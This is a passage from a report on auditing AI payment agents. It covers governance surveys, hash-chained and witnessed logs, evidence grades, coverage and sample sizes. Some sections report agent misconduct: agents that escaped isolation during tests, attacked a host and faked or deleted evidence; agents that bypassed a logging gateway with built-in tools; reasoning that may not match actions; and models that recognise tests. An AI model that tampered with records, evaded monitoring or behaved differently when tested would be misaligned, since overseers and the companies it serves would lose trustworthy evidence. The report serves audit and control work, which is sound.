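Surveys from 2026 suggest that AI policies are more common than tests of them, but the sponsors sell audits, advice, insurance or software, and may benefit if companies feel unprepared. Risk & Insurance's *AI Training Surges Across Organizations, but Governance Frameworks Lag Behind* (2026) reports on a survey by the insurance broker Gallagher. Workiva, which sells reporting software, published *One in Four Executives Say AI Errors Have Reached External Audiences* (2026). Compare the Cloud's *A Quarter of Finance Executives Have Watched AI Errors Reach Their Boards* (2026) gives the size of Workiva's sample.

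| Survey | Respondents | Subject of the question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EY, reported by Neely | 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies worth over $1 billion | Has a formal AI governance policy | 98% |
| Schellman | 525 US professionals at companies with at least 500 employees and $100 million in revenue | Has a formal AI governance policy | 57% |
| Schellman | The same | Could pass an AI compliance audit today | 74% |
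| Gallagher, reported by Risk & Insurance | More than 1,200 businesses worldwide | Has no formal AI risk management framework | 43% |
| Grant Thornton | 950 senior business leaders | Lacks strong confidence of passing an independent AI governance audit within 90 days | 78% |
| Grant Thornton | The same | Has a tested plan for responding to AI incidents | 20% |
| Workiva | Executives, in a survey of 2,272 professionals and 367 investors | Internal audits found AI errors that had reached the board or outside audiences | 26% |

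EY's figure for policies is much higher than Schellman's, probably in part because EY surveyed larger companies. Grant Thornton asked about strong confidence in passing an independent audit, while Schellman asked only whether respondents believed they could pass, so their audit results don't necessarily conflict. At least 17% of Schellman's respondents believed they could pass despite having no formal AI governance policy, which suggests that some had a fairly lenient audit in mind.

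In the survey behind Schellman's press release, 27% of companies described their own governance programme as fully mature. The press release claims that only these companies are actually ready for an audit, but nobody audited them to check. Other surveys that asked people to rate their own governance got similar results. In Compliance Week and konaAI's *AI & Compliance Survey* (2026), about 25% of 193 compliance, risk and audit leaders reported a strong framework. GRC Report's *Deloitte Survey Finds Enterprises Charging Ahead With AI Agents* puts mature governance of agents at 21%, based on 3,235 business and IT leaders in 24 countries.

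Staff do not always follow governance policies. *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that 47% of the decision-makers EY surveyed knew that their organisation had bypassed its governance processes to deploy AI faster. *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a larger survey of 1,754 business and government leaders by EY and Oxford Economics. In that survey, 41% let agents make or approve material decisions, but only 6% had monitoring, detection and recovery across most or all of their agents.

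There is less information about testing. *AI in the Audit Room* (Klokner, 2026) states that far fewer organisations test their AI policies than have them. *AI Use Has Reached 90% in Internal Audit* (Loupe, 2026) reports that 77% of internal audit functions include AI assessments in their plans, but an assessment might mean anything from reading a policy to attempting a forbidden payment. In a Gartner (2026) poll of 743 audit professionals, 30% used AI for audit testing, but this figure covers auditors' own tools, not how often they test their companies' agents. None of these figures shows how many organisations test individual controls for both design and operation.

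Neely reports that in EY's survey of large companies, 92% of those that put AI deployments through a formal assurance review found problems, and that the reviews changed decisions about deployment. Companies that choose to hold such reviews may differ from the rest, and EY sells the reviews. Even so, a company that has a policy but has never tested its controls should expect a review to find problems.

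## Whether an agent's records can be trusted as evidence

An auditor who tests the $10,000 limit relies on records of approvals and payments. The company under audit usually keeps those records, so someone who wanted to hide an unapproved payment might be able to change them.

Agents can interfere with records too. Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, starts from an incident in which OpenAI's models got around isolation controls during internal cybersecurity tests and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, documented attempts to fake, edit or delete evidence in the transcripts, and a few demonstrations of faked tool calls succeeded. Brömme concludes that evidence about agents should not depend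 only on records the agents can change. For the payments agent, the simplest precaution is for the payment tool to write a log that the agent cannot access.

### The evidence chain for one payment

Suppose the agent pays a $14,000 invoice for copier paper on 3 March, after someone in the finance department approves it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes recording every action in eight fields, including what the model proposed, which rules the system checked, who approved the action, what ran and what changed. The table adapts those fields to this payment and adds the original request and record retention.

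| Link | Record for this payment | What a reviewer cannot establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The invoice as it arrived, with the sender and time | Why the agent started a payment |
| Agent identity | The agent's own credential and the department it was acting for | Whether this agent, another agent or an employee made the payment |
| Model and prompt version | The model version and the instructions in use on 3 March | Whether tests of the current version apply to this payment |
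| Rule in force | The limit and the list of approvers on 3 March | Whether the payment needed approval, and from whom |
| Data read | The invoice, order and goods receipt as the agent read them | Whether the match was right |
| Tool call | The payment the agent requested and the command the tool sent to the bank | Whether the agent or the tool caused a wrong amount |
| Approval | The approver's signature on this supplier, invoice and amount, with the time | Whether an authorised person approved this payment before it left |
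| Ledger entry | The entry in the accounts and the bank's confirmation | Whether the money left and the accounts show the right amount |
| Retention | The deletion date for each record and a log of deletions | Whether a missing record expired on schedule or someone removed it |

A missing link in an agent's records can lead a reviewer to the wrong conclusion without any sign of a problem. For example, if a company raises its approval limit for payments to $15,000 in June and keeps only the current rule, an auditor the following January would wrongly conclude that a March payment between the old and new limits didn't need approval.

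The approval needs particular care because a log entry with a manager's name and a time might belong to another payment, or to an earlier version of the same request. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a cryptographic signature that ties the approver to the specific action. If the agent changed the amount from $14,000 to $16,000 after the approval, the signature would no longer match.

The nine records also need a shared payment number, or the reviewer has to guess which approval belongs to which tool call. ProofWeave avoids this by joining the records as the action happens. Consistent fields also make the records easier to search. When Bindschaedler and colleagues planted a failure in a simulated log and looked for the relevant rule check, a text search returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search on the structured fields returned just that one. They wrote both the failure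 and the queries, and compared their design with a very basic log, so a company with good logging software should expect a smaller improvement.

### How a reviewer can detect a changed record

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and a changed file almost certainly gives a different one. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also depends on the hash before it, so changing one entry affects every later hash.

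Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, so this example uses a simplified one. Each hash is the remainder when 31 times the previous hash, plus the amount in dollars, is divided by 997. The first entry uses 0 as the previous hash. In the example, a manager approved only $12,000 of a $14,000 invoice, a faulty payment tool paid the full amount, and an administrator later changed the approval to $14,000 to hide the mistake.

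| Entry | Amount | Original hash | Hash recalculated after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment request | $14,000 | 42 | 42 |
| Approval | $12,000, later changed to $14,000 | 341 | 347 |
| Payment | $14,000 | 643 | 829 |
| Next payment | $6,000 | 11 | 792 |

The original hash for the approval is 341, the remainder when 42 × 31 + 12,000 = 13,302 is divided by 997. If the administrator changes only the amount, the log still contains 341, but an auditor who repeats the calculation gets 347 and knows that something has changed.

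An administrator who controls the whole log can replace the later hashes too. The false chain would then be consistent throughout, and the auditor could detect it only by comparing its last hash, 792, with a copy of the original last hash, 11, kept somewhere the administrator could not reach. Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, describes a gateway that checks agents' tool calls and logs them in a hash chain, and acknowledges that it has the same weakness. The toy hash has only 997 possible values, so a forger could quickly find a false entry that produces the original hash. SHA-256, a common real hash function, has about 10⁷⁷ possible values.

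The outside copy does not have to reveal the company's payments. In a Merkle tree, a program hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, called the root, remains. The company sends the root to an outside witness, such as its external auditor, a timestamping service or a public blockchain. To prove later that an entry was one of 100 under that root, the company needs to show only that entry and about seven hashes. The witness can also confirm that each new version of the log still contains the old one.

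Bindschaedler and colleagues tested how much each layer adds by tampering with ten positions in a simulated log of 10,000 events. A hash chain alone detected edits and deletions at nine of them. It missed tampering with the last entry, because no later entry depended on it. Adding Merkle trees made that tampering detectable too. Neither layer detected a fork, in which an operator keeps two versions of the log and shows them to different people, because each version is consistent on its own. Comparing the logs with Merkle roots on a blockchain detected the fork every time, with no false alarms. The results assume that the reviewer has reliable copies of the hashes and the original log. Someone who takes over the recording system can still write false new entries and change recent ones that no witnessed root covers yet.

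The researchers think a hash chain is enough for internal audit if the storage prevents overwriting. They recommend a public blockchain only when organisations in a dispute have not agreed on a neutral witness. The company with the payments agent could email a root to its external auditor every hour.

Signatures are meant to show who made a record. If only the finance manager holds the signing key, an administrator cannot forge the manager's approval. In Kodathala's gateway, however, the user and the gateway share a secret key. The gateway can therefore check that a message is genuine, but an outsider can't rule out that the gateway's operator created the signature.

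With attested execution, the agent or its recorder runs in a protected area of a processor. The hardware signs a report identifying the code and settings it loaded, and the auditor checks these against the published version. If the signing key for the log exists only inside that protected area, an administrator cannot write a false entry elsewhere and pass it off as the agent's. Attestation only identifies the code, which may still contain mistakes.

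### Four grades of evidence

Ghanem and Al-Bander combine these techniques into a scale that grades evidence by who could still alter or invent a record without detection. They grade the auditor's independence separately.

| Grade | Evidence | Who could still alter or invent it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent's own account | The agent, the operator or the provider |
| 1 | Logs that the provider controls | The operator or the provider |
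| 2 | Signed records in a Merkle log with an outside witness | The provider, by inventing a record before it enters the log |
| 3 | Signed and witnessed records from attested execution | Someone who compromises the protected hardware or its attestation keys |

An audit gets the grade of the weakest record its opinion relies on. If the approvals are grade 2 but the agent's matches are in an ordinary provider log, the evidence as a whole is grade 1. In one of the paper's examples, an operator changes a procurement agent's list of exceptions after the event. With ordinary logs, even an auditor appointed by a regulator could not detect the change.

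The paper suggests a minimum of grade 1 for low-risk uses, grade 2 for high-risk uses and grade 3 for safety-critical uses, but calls these figures placeholders. Grade 2 seems reasonable for the payments agent, because the people with the most reason to alter its log are probably inside the company.

The scale undervalues some ordinary audit evidence. Under the paper's procedure, a plain statement that the auditor gets directly from the bank would score no higher than 1, because nobody has put it in a witnessed log. Yet neither the company nor the agent's provider can change the bank's copy. To confirm how much money left the account, an auditor should prefer that statement to a grade 3 record of what the agent asked the bank to do.

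### Integrity and coverage

The grades measure integrity, meaning whether anyone could have changed a record, but not coverage, meaning how much of what happened the record includes. Ghanem and Al-Bander illustrate the difference with a register that monitors 3,413 public web addresses and had made 4,734 observations of them.

The register's owner had to exclude 82 addresses because the program might have read only part of the page. For 74 of them, the program stopped reading at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, its maximum. The other eight were compressed pages that the program also cut off at a limit. A hash of a partial page provides no evidence about the rest of the page, even if the hash is correct, signed and witnessed.

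The register also recorded 298 pages whose hash changed between observations. On 294 of them, the number of bytes stayed the same, so a program that compared only lengths would have missed those changes. Such a program could also miss a changed payment record, since changing $14,000 to $41,000 adds no characters.

The figures originally come from *Declared Scope, and a Graded Instrument* (October 2026) and describe Certisyn's own register on 12 October. Joel Hillier of Certisyn, a provider of verification infrastructure, wrote the paper in response to an earlier version of the grading paper. Certisyn has a commercial interest in the subject, and a disclosure to the IETF, an internet standards body, lists its provisional patent application for anchoring verification records to public ledgers. The figures illustrate how a sound hash can mislead, but they come from web pages and do not measure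 how often agents' logs have gaps.

Ghanem and Al-Bander adopt Hillier's remedy of attaching a declaration of scope to every record that supports the auditor's opinion. The declaration states whether the observation finished, which population it came from, and what it excluded and why. Hillier (2026) had already proposed a standard vocabulary for these declarations in *The Coverage Attestation Profile (CAP-1)*.

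In the earlier test of the $10,000 limit, the file exported from the payments agent's log lacked three of the year's 412 large orders. A hash of that file would have matched even though the file was incomplete. With a declaration of scope that gave the time of the export, the auditor would have known to look for later payments.

Brömme (2026), in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, offers a simple measure of coverage:

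*C* = *M* / *N*

Coverage is *M*/*N*, where *N* is the number of events that should have left a record and *M* is the number of those for which the reviewer finds a valid one. If *N* comes from the bank's list, the exported log's coverage is 409/412, or 99.3%. If the company counted the expected orders from the log itself, it would get 409/409 and report full coverage. Brömme therefore requires *N* to come from an independent source, and warns that even a score of 100% covers only the events that someone expected.

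An agent can also act outside the system that records it. Kodathala tested the gateway with two agent systems and left their built-in tools switched on. The model carried out the sensitive action with a built-in tool and bypassed the gateway, so the gateway's log would have been intact but missing the action. Kodathala's strongest remedy is to keep passwords on the gateway and release them only for authorised calls. If the payments agent has no bank credentials of its own, it can pay only through the payment tool, which keeps a log.

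Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not a goal of their recorder. They suggest that attested execution could later make the recorder harder to bypass, because a reviewer could check that the gateway was running the published code. An independent record, such as the bank's, would still be useful for actions that never reached the gateway.

### Which claims a record supports

Even a complete and unaltered record supports only certain conclusions. Brömme's evidence model divides each claim into the event, the property claimed, the mechanism that supports it, the assumptions behind it, its limits, and the threat it addresses. The table applies some of these categories to the $14,000 payment.

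| Record | Claim it supports | What it does not establish |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the approval | The stored approval is the one the company hashed | That the approval was true when someone recorded it |
| Witness's copy of the hash | The approval record existed by the time the witness received the hash | Exactly when the manager approved the payment |
| Manager's signature | Someone used the manager's key | What the manager intended |
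| Approval with the policy version | Someone recorded a decision under that policy | That the manager had authority or understood the request |
| Sequence numbers | The system recorded the approval before the payment | That the approval caused the payment |
| Auditor's finding | The auditor compared selected records with the policy | That the company complied with the law |

In Brömme's example, approval ae-0042, a human analyst approves an agent's action under version 1.3 of a policy. The record includes the analyst, the agent, the policy version, the time and a link to the previous record, and is signed by the analyst and two parts of the evidence system. If the analyst's key is secure, this is good evidence against anyone who later denies the approval or tries to change it. A reviewer would also need the list of roles in force that day to establish that the analyst had authority to approve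 the action.

A reviewer can easily get the order of events wrong. Suppose the agent pays at 3:02 p.m., the manager approves at 3:10 p.m., and the company sends both records to the witness at 4 p.m. The witness can confirm only that both records existed by 4 p.m. In the black box paper, Brömme recommends that one controller number the events as they arrive and link each to the one before, so that the reviewer doesn't have to infer their order from when the records reached the witness.

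The black box, named after an aircraft's flight recorder, is a procedure for making such records. The system captures an event, puts it into a standard format, hashes it, sends the hash outside, and issues a certificate that a reviewer can later verify. The standard format matters because "$14,000.00" and "14000" mean the same thing but give different hashes. Brömme also lists which events to preserve for each control objective. The company would keep the request and the decision for human oversight, and the tool's parameters and result to show that the right action ran.

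Brömme points out that a company can document a control faithfully and still have designed or applied it incorrectly. For the $18,000 order that a supplier billed as two $9,000 invoices, the chain would contain the correct invoices, the rule as written, and two properly recorded checks that found no approval was necessary. Every hash and signature would match, even though $18,000 had left the company without approval.

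Good records help an auditor who thinks to total the payments for each order, but checking the records' integrity would not reveal the fault. Both of Brömme's papers are conceptual and include no test on a working system, so they are more useful for deciding what an auditor may conclude than for predicting how many failures the auditor will find.

### The agent's written reasoning

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, but this text is evidence only of what the model wrote, so it is not a substitute for a missing record of what the agent did. For example, the log might contain the sentence "The goods receipt confirms 120 reams, so the invoice matches" even if the agent never opened the receipt or misread it. Hashing and signing the text would protect it from later changes but would not make it more accurate.

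IMDA warns that an agent's written reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions. This also applies to reasoning that looks harmless, so an auditor can't treat the absence of suspicious reasoning as a sign that the agent behaved properly.

Bindschaedler and colleagues have their recorder log the action the model proposed, but none of its reasoning. They argue that the form of reasoning varies between providers and model versions, that it can expose private information or intellectual property, and that a provider's contract may prohibit logging it.

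Leaving a payments agent's reasoning out of its records entirely may go too far. If the agent wrote that it would split a payment because the tool had rejected the full amount, an investigator would want to read that. The company could keep the reasoning for a limited period, where its contract allows, and use it to decide what to investigate.

Some reasoning can also be checked. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes explanations that someone can test from stories that justify a result afterwards. If the agent accepted 24 cartons as 120 reams and wrote that each carton holds five, the auditor can look up the carton size in the supplier's catalogue. The auditor can also change the carton size in a test copy and see whether the agent's answer changes. The auditor uses the written reasoning only to decide what to check,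 and the evidence is the catalogue or the test result.

### Privacy, cost and retention

Keeping tamper-evident records takes little computing time or storage. For each event, the full version of Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder took about 48 microseconds and stored 512 bytes, compared with 272 bytes for a plain log. Storing 100,000 events would therefore take about 51 megabytes. Anchoring them in batches of 100 would cost an estimated $2.30 on a low-cost blockchain network, but $6,885 on Ethereum's main network. The events were mostly simulated, and the estimates leave out the staff who manage the keys, investigate mismatches and answer auditors' requests. Those staff will probably cost much more than the storage.

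Smaller batches shorten the time in which an attacker could change entries that have no witness yet. At one event per second, a batch of 100 leaves entries exposed for less than two minutes. For a payments agent that handles 100 invoices a day, the same batch size would leave entries exposed for up to a day, so the agent should send roots at fixed times, however few entries there are.

Privacy limits how much the company should record. An invoice can contain a self-employed supplier's home address and bank details, and an agent that reads a whole mailbox may copy private messages into its log. Brömme advises keeping sensitive content in the company's own controlled storage and sending only hashes outside. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that higher evidence grades tend to mean keeping more records for longer, and recommend reserving tamper-evident storage for the records that support the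 auditor's opinion.

Encryption can limit what an auditor sees. In the flight recorder, each event has its own key, so the company can decrypt three events for an auditor and keep the other 997 encrypted. This selective access depends on the company's cooperation, because anyone who obtains the key for a whole batch, perhaps through a court order, can decrypt every event in it.

The company may also have to delete personal data without breaking the hash chain. Kodathala's gateway erases the encrypted content but keeps the row, its hashes and the decision, then logs the deletion as a new entry, so a reviewer can still verify, for example, that the system allowed a payment on 3 March. In the flight recorder, anyone with the batch key can regenerate an event's deleted key, so the company has to destroy or replace the batch key too. Whether this satisfies the EU's data protection law would depend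 on the circumstances, and Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that it does.

Deletion also limits the audit, because once the March goods receipt is gone, an auditor can confirm that a match took place but cannot repeat it. The company should therefore keep the content at least until the annual audit is complete and any payment dispute has ended. This will usually be longer than the six-month minimum that EU law sets for the logs of high-risk systems.

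Recording less about routine events saves money and protects privacy. Brömme suggests anchoring high-impact events such as approvals and permission changes immediately, while routine messages stay in local storage and go into periodic batches. The company should be careful about using payment size to decide which events are routine. If it kept full records only for payments above $10,000, it would have the least evidence about the $9,000 payments that suppliers or agents can use to get around the limit.

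## How many tests show that a control works

With complete records, an auditor can examine any payment the agent made, but still has to decide how many to examine. The number depends on what carries out the control. If ordinary software does, one careful test may be enough for several years. If the control depends on a model's judgement, it could still fail many times even after passing 60 tests without a failure.

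### When one test is enough

The PCAOB lets auditors reuse an earlier test of a fully automated control, because such controls rarely break down through human error. It calls this strategy benchmarking. The auditor tests the control once to establish a baseline. In later years, the auditor confirms that the control has not changed and tests the company's controls over program changes, access and computer operations. If those controls work, the auditor can conclude that the automated control still works without repeating the original test.

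The PCAOB sets no expiry date for the baseline. Protiviti (2022), a consultancy, describes three years as the usual interval before retesting, or sooner if the configuration changes significantly. The auditor should also ask whether the business has changed in ways that make the control ineffective. In the PCAOB's example, a control designed for files with only positive amounts stops being effective when credits start to appear as negative amounts.

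Benchmarking works best for stable software when the auditor can identify the program that contains the control and find out when it last changed. The data matters as well as the code, because a program that calculates interest correctly will still give wrong answers if its table contains the wrong rate.

### Two versions of a bank-detail check

Suppose the company wants every payment to go to an account that someone has verified with the supplier. It could build this check into the payment tool or leave it to the agent.

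In the software version, the tool compares the account number in the agent's request with the verified number on the supplier's record, and blocks the payment if they differ. The auditor tries a correct number, a number with one wrong digit, and a supplier with no verified account. Each case follows a different path through the code, so "one test" means one test of each path. The auditor then checks the tool's change history and who can edit the verified numbers. If a clerk working alone can replace a verified number with a fraudster's, the tool can work as designed and still pay the fraudster.

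In the agent version, the instructions say "Make sure the bank details are genuine, and refer suspicious changes to the finance department." The auditor submits an invoice with a new account number and a note claiming that the finance director has confirmed the change by phone. The agent refuses to pay, but it might pay the same invoice on the next run, or another invoice with a more convincing note.

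The agent version is poorly suited to benchmarking because the auditor cannot trace the decision to a defined piece of code, and the model or instructions may change several times a year. The agent's answers can also vary from run to run, so the auditor has to estimate how often it fails.

### How consistently agents repeat a task

In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) analysed 2,957 runs of AI systems on two synthetic financial tasks, each with 50 cases. In one task, agents investigated a data problem and chose whether to fix it automatically, escalate it or quarantine the record. Claude Sonnet 4 attempted each case three times. It reached the same decision every time in 84% of cases, but used the same tools in the same order in only 26%.

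In a case with a negative trade price, all three runs ended in "quarantine", but only one called the tool that escalates the problem to a person. An auditor who compared only the final decisions would have missed this difference.

Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, made the same decisions and used the same sequence of tools in all eight runs of each of the other task's 50 cases. These figures measure agreement between runs, not accuracy, and they may be too high because the software recorded a default decision when it could not find one in the model's answer.

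The number of runs also affects how consistent an agent appears. If an agent gives one answer 90% of the time and another answer 10% of the time, three runs will all agree about 73% of the time, but eight runs only about 43%. A company should therefore compare two agents only after running them the same number of times.

Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, such as scheduling meetings and searching email. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between runs was 0.87 for the order in which agents used tools and 0.69 for the details they gave those tools. The similarity of those details was 0.52 for ambiguous requests and 0.72 for clearer ones. The agents completed 77.1% of the runs correctly.

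Variation in the details did not predict failure in Yagubyan's tasks, since it often came from harmless differences such as the wording of a search. In a payment, however, the details include the amount and the account number. The effect of ambiguity suggests that replacing "genuine" with "identical to the verified number" would be an easy way to improve the agent version of the bank check.

Both experiments relied mainly on models from 2024 and 2025, and newer models can be more consistent. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) ran a weaker and a stronger model three times on cases that required diagnosing the cause of a fault. The weaker model solved 32–36% of the cases in some runs but not others, compared with 7–8% for the stronger one. But in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), a Claude Sonnet agent attempted 87 tasks five times each and passed 24 at least once but only 12 every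 time. The share of tasks with varying results also differed between rounds. It was 25% for the 87 tasks, but 46% in a separate round that used 50 of them and the same configuration.

*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) suggests that auditors replay a sample of past decisions and report how often the results match the originals and why they differ. The model version and configuration recorded in the evidence chain help the auditor tell ordinary variation from the effect of an update.

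### What a sample without failures proves

Suppose the agent makes 2,000 payments a month and should check the bank details before each one. It fails to do this properly for an unknown share *p* of payments. A randomly chosen payment passes the auditor's test with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* independent tests all pass with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*.

The auditor wants to know how high *p* could be if no test fails. At 95% confidence, the limit is the value of *p* at which a sample with no failures would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives:

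*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Tests, all passed | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Failed checks in 2,000 payments at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | 226 |
| 60 | 4.9% | 97 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 20 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2 |

These figures are upper limits on the failure rate, not estimates of it. An agent that passes 25 tests may never fail, but the auditor cannot rule out 226 failed checks a month. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives nearly the same limits for larger samples. To show that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, the auditor needs about 3,000 tests without a failure, or six weeks of the company's payments. A single failure in 60 tests raises the limit from 4.9% to about 7.7%.

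A better model does not reduce the number of tests needed, because the formula depends only on how many tests the auditor ran. Enforcing the control in software can reduce it. The 40 orders on the test sheet for the $10,000 limit could not, by themselves, rule out a failure rate as high as 7.2%. But the auditor had already tested the code, so the sample mainly had to show that the block stayed on.

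### What breaks the calculation

The formula assumes independent tests, and running one invoice 3,000 times does not provide them. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, simulated 20 tasks with 20 attempts at each. Treating all 400 results as independent gave a standard error, which measures the uncertainty in the average, of 0.025. Allowing for the fact that there were only 20 tasks gave 0.073, about 2.9 times as much. The variance, which is the square of the standard error, has two parts:

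variance = *v*/*M* + *q*/(*N* × *M*)

Here *M* is the number of tasks and *N* is the number of attempts at each. The true success rate varies between tasks by an amount *v*, and results vary between attempts at the same task by an average amount *q*. Extra attempts at each task reduce only the uncertainty that comes from *q*. They also cannot correct an unrepresentative choice of tasks, so an auditor who wants to know how an agent handles 2,000 invoices needs to test it on many different invoices.

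If the agent's model or instructions change during the year, the auditor has fewer tests of each version. Spreading 60 tests evenly over three versions gives 20 for each, and 20 tests without a failure can't rule out a failure rate as high as 13.9%. The auditor should combine the tests only if the versions behave alike, which the auditor doesn't yet know. Even rewording the instructions without changing their meaning could affect the agent's behavior, since Rabanser and colleagues found that many models handled technical faults well but remained sensitive to paraphrased instructions.

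Failures also tend to cluster. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave agents three attempts at each analytical task. In the "divert" category, 11 of 13 agents did not get all three attempts right on any task. A random sample still puts an upper limit on the average failure rate, but an average can hide a group of cases that always fail. Suppose the agent mishandles every invoice from foreign suppliers that use a different format for account numbers, and such invoices make up 1% of payments. The agent would fail 20 times a month, and a random sample of 60 payments would have a 55% chance of including none of those failures.

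The failure rate also doesn't measure the damage. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes most agent failures as harmless and a few as catastrophic. Two failed checks a month might delay an order of printer paper, or they might let a $900,000 payment go to a thief.

The failure rate on ordinary invoices does not predict losses from fraud, because a fraudster who finds a note that persuades the agent can use it again. Random samples also contain few useful cases. If ten invoices a month arrive with changed bank details, a random sample of 60 payments will include 0.3 of them on average. The auditor therefore needs to create such invoices and test the agent on them.

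The limit applies only to the population the auditor sampled. If 2% of payments are missing from the agent's log, the auditor has to allow for the possibility that they all failed, which raises the limit for 60 tests from 4.9% to 6.8%.

### Splitting the sample by version and risk

An auditor can deal with several of these problems by dividing the payments into groups before choosing the sample. Suppose the provider replaces the model at the end of March and the company rewrites the instructions at the end of July. Suppose also that about 20 payments a month are riskier because the supplier is new or the bank details on the invoice have changed.

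| Period | Payments | Expected share of one random sample of 60 | Routine payments tested after the split | Higher-risk payments tested after the split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 6,000 | 15 | 60 | All 60 |
| April to July | 8,000 | 20 | 60 | All 80 |
| August to December | 10,000 | 25 | 60 | All 100 |

With one random sample, the auditor would have about 15 tests of the first version, which give a limit of 18.1%, and would probably see no more than one higher-risk payment all year. After the split, 60 routine tests of each version without a failure give a limit of 4.9%. The auditor examines every higher-risk payment, so those results have no sampling error. This takes 420 tests instead of 60, so a company that changes its agent every month will pay much more for the same assurance.

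The product team should test each version with invented fraudulent invoices when it is released, and keep the results. By the following January, the provider may have withdrawn the old model, and the auditor would be able to test only the current one.

### Testing the whole process

Testing more invoices will not help if the tests cover the wrong part of the system. *Beyond Component Testing* (July 2026, since updated) identifies five ways agents violate the assumptions of ordinary software testing. The table applies them to the payments agent.

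| Assumption in ordinary testing | How agents depart from it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The same test gives the same result | An agent can take different paths from the same starting point | The agent refuses a new account number once and accepts it the next time |
| Tests of the parts support claims about the whole | Failures can arise from the way the parts work together | The match and the payment limit both work, but the agent pays twice after a late confirmation |
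| Requirements are exact | Goals are partial and depend on context | The agent has to decide which changes are "suspicious" |
| Test conditions are stable | Outside services, data and people change | A large supplier adopts a new invoice layout |
| A system that is correct at release stays correct | Memory, updates and new ways of working change behaviour | The company rewrites the instructions in July |

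The paper concludes that testers should examine an agent's whole course of action in realistic conditions and gather new evidence after release. Component tests are still necessary. The auditor's walkthroughs of the payments agent should therefore include a few invoices for which a tool responds late or a document changes halfway through.

The researchers screened 4,767 records and selected 262 papers. Of these, 105 were mainly about behaviour and only 14 about whether evidence stays valid over time. An auditor will therefore find plenty of advice on testing an agent before release, but much less on how long the results last. One reviewer did the screening. The counts show what researchers have studied, but nobody assessed the papers' quality.

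### When a model recognises a test

Pre-release tests are also less informative if the model can tell that they are tests. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 transcripts of AI evaluations and 333 of real use, and asked 12 models to tell them apart. A model's score is roughly the chance that it rates a random evaluation as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

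The researchers asked the models directly whether they were being tested, so the scores measure the ability to recognise a test. They do not show how often a model considers this possibility unprompted, or whether it then behaves differently. A model that recognises a test might behave better because someone is watching, or worse because it treats its actions as having no real consequences.

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they know or suspect they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews one study in which telling models they were being tested had little effect, and others in which it made them refuse more requests or take fewer covert actions. In *SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous tasks when its reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39%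 when it did not. However, the researchers found no systematic effect on outcomes, and in one case a model suspected a test but still carried out the hazardous instruction.

Some evaluators already discount good results for this reason. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. The AI publication Transformer reported that Apollo Research, which tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, did not consider the model's low rate of misbehaviour substantial evidence either way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

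*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that it may be impossible to keep models from recognizing some tests, because evaluators often test high-stakes situations in which nobody yet uses the models. A payments agent is easier to test realistically because it handles invoices every day. The product team could take real invoices from last year and change one detail in each, instead of inventing a "Test Supplier 1" that bills exactly $10,000. It could also add a few false invoices to the live queue, with the same precaution as for the nightly dummy payment.

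The company should treat results from before release as provisional until it has compared them with a sample of live payments. If the agent fails more often in live use, it may have recognised the tests, or live invoices may be harder. In either case, the earlier tests would have underestimated the live failure rate. The software version of the bank-detail check avoids the problem of test recognition because it compares the numbers in the same way whether or not it is being tested.

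### Tolerance ranges and failures with no tolerance

Since agents will sometimes fail, COSO suggests that the definition of a control failure may need to change. It expects organisations to rely less on a single pass or fail and more on acceptable ranges for measures such as accuracy, data leakage, bias, explainability, security, and how quickly the model changes.

For the payments agent, the company might let the agent send up to 5% of valid invoices to a person unnecessarily, because each one takes that person only a few minutes. It might allow 2% of payments to appear under the wrong expense category, which an accountant can correct later. Separate limits are more informative than one accuracy score, which would count a misfiled payment and a stolen one as the same kind of error.

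The auditor should compare the tolerance with the upper confidence limit on the failure rate, not just the rate observed in the sample. To support a tolerance of 2% at 95% confidence, the auditor needs 149 tests with no failures, or 236 with at most one. The auditor has to choose between these plans before testing starts. Managers who add tests after each failure until the figure looks acceptable will eventually approve some agents whose failure rate exceeds the tolerance.

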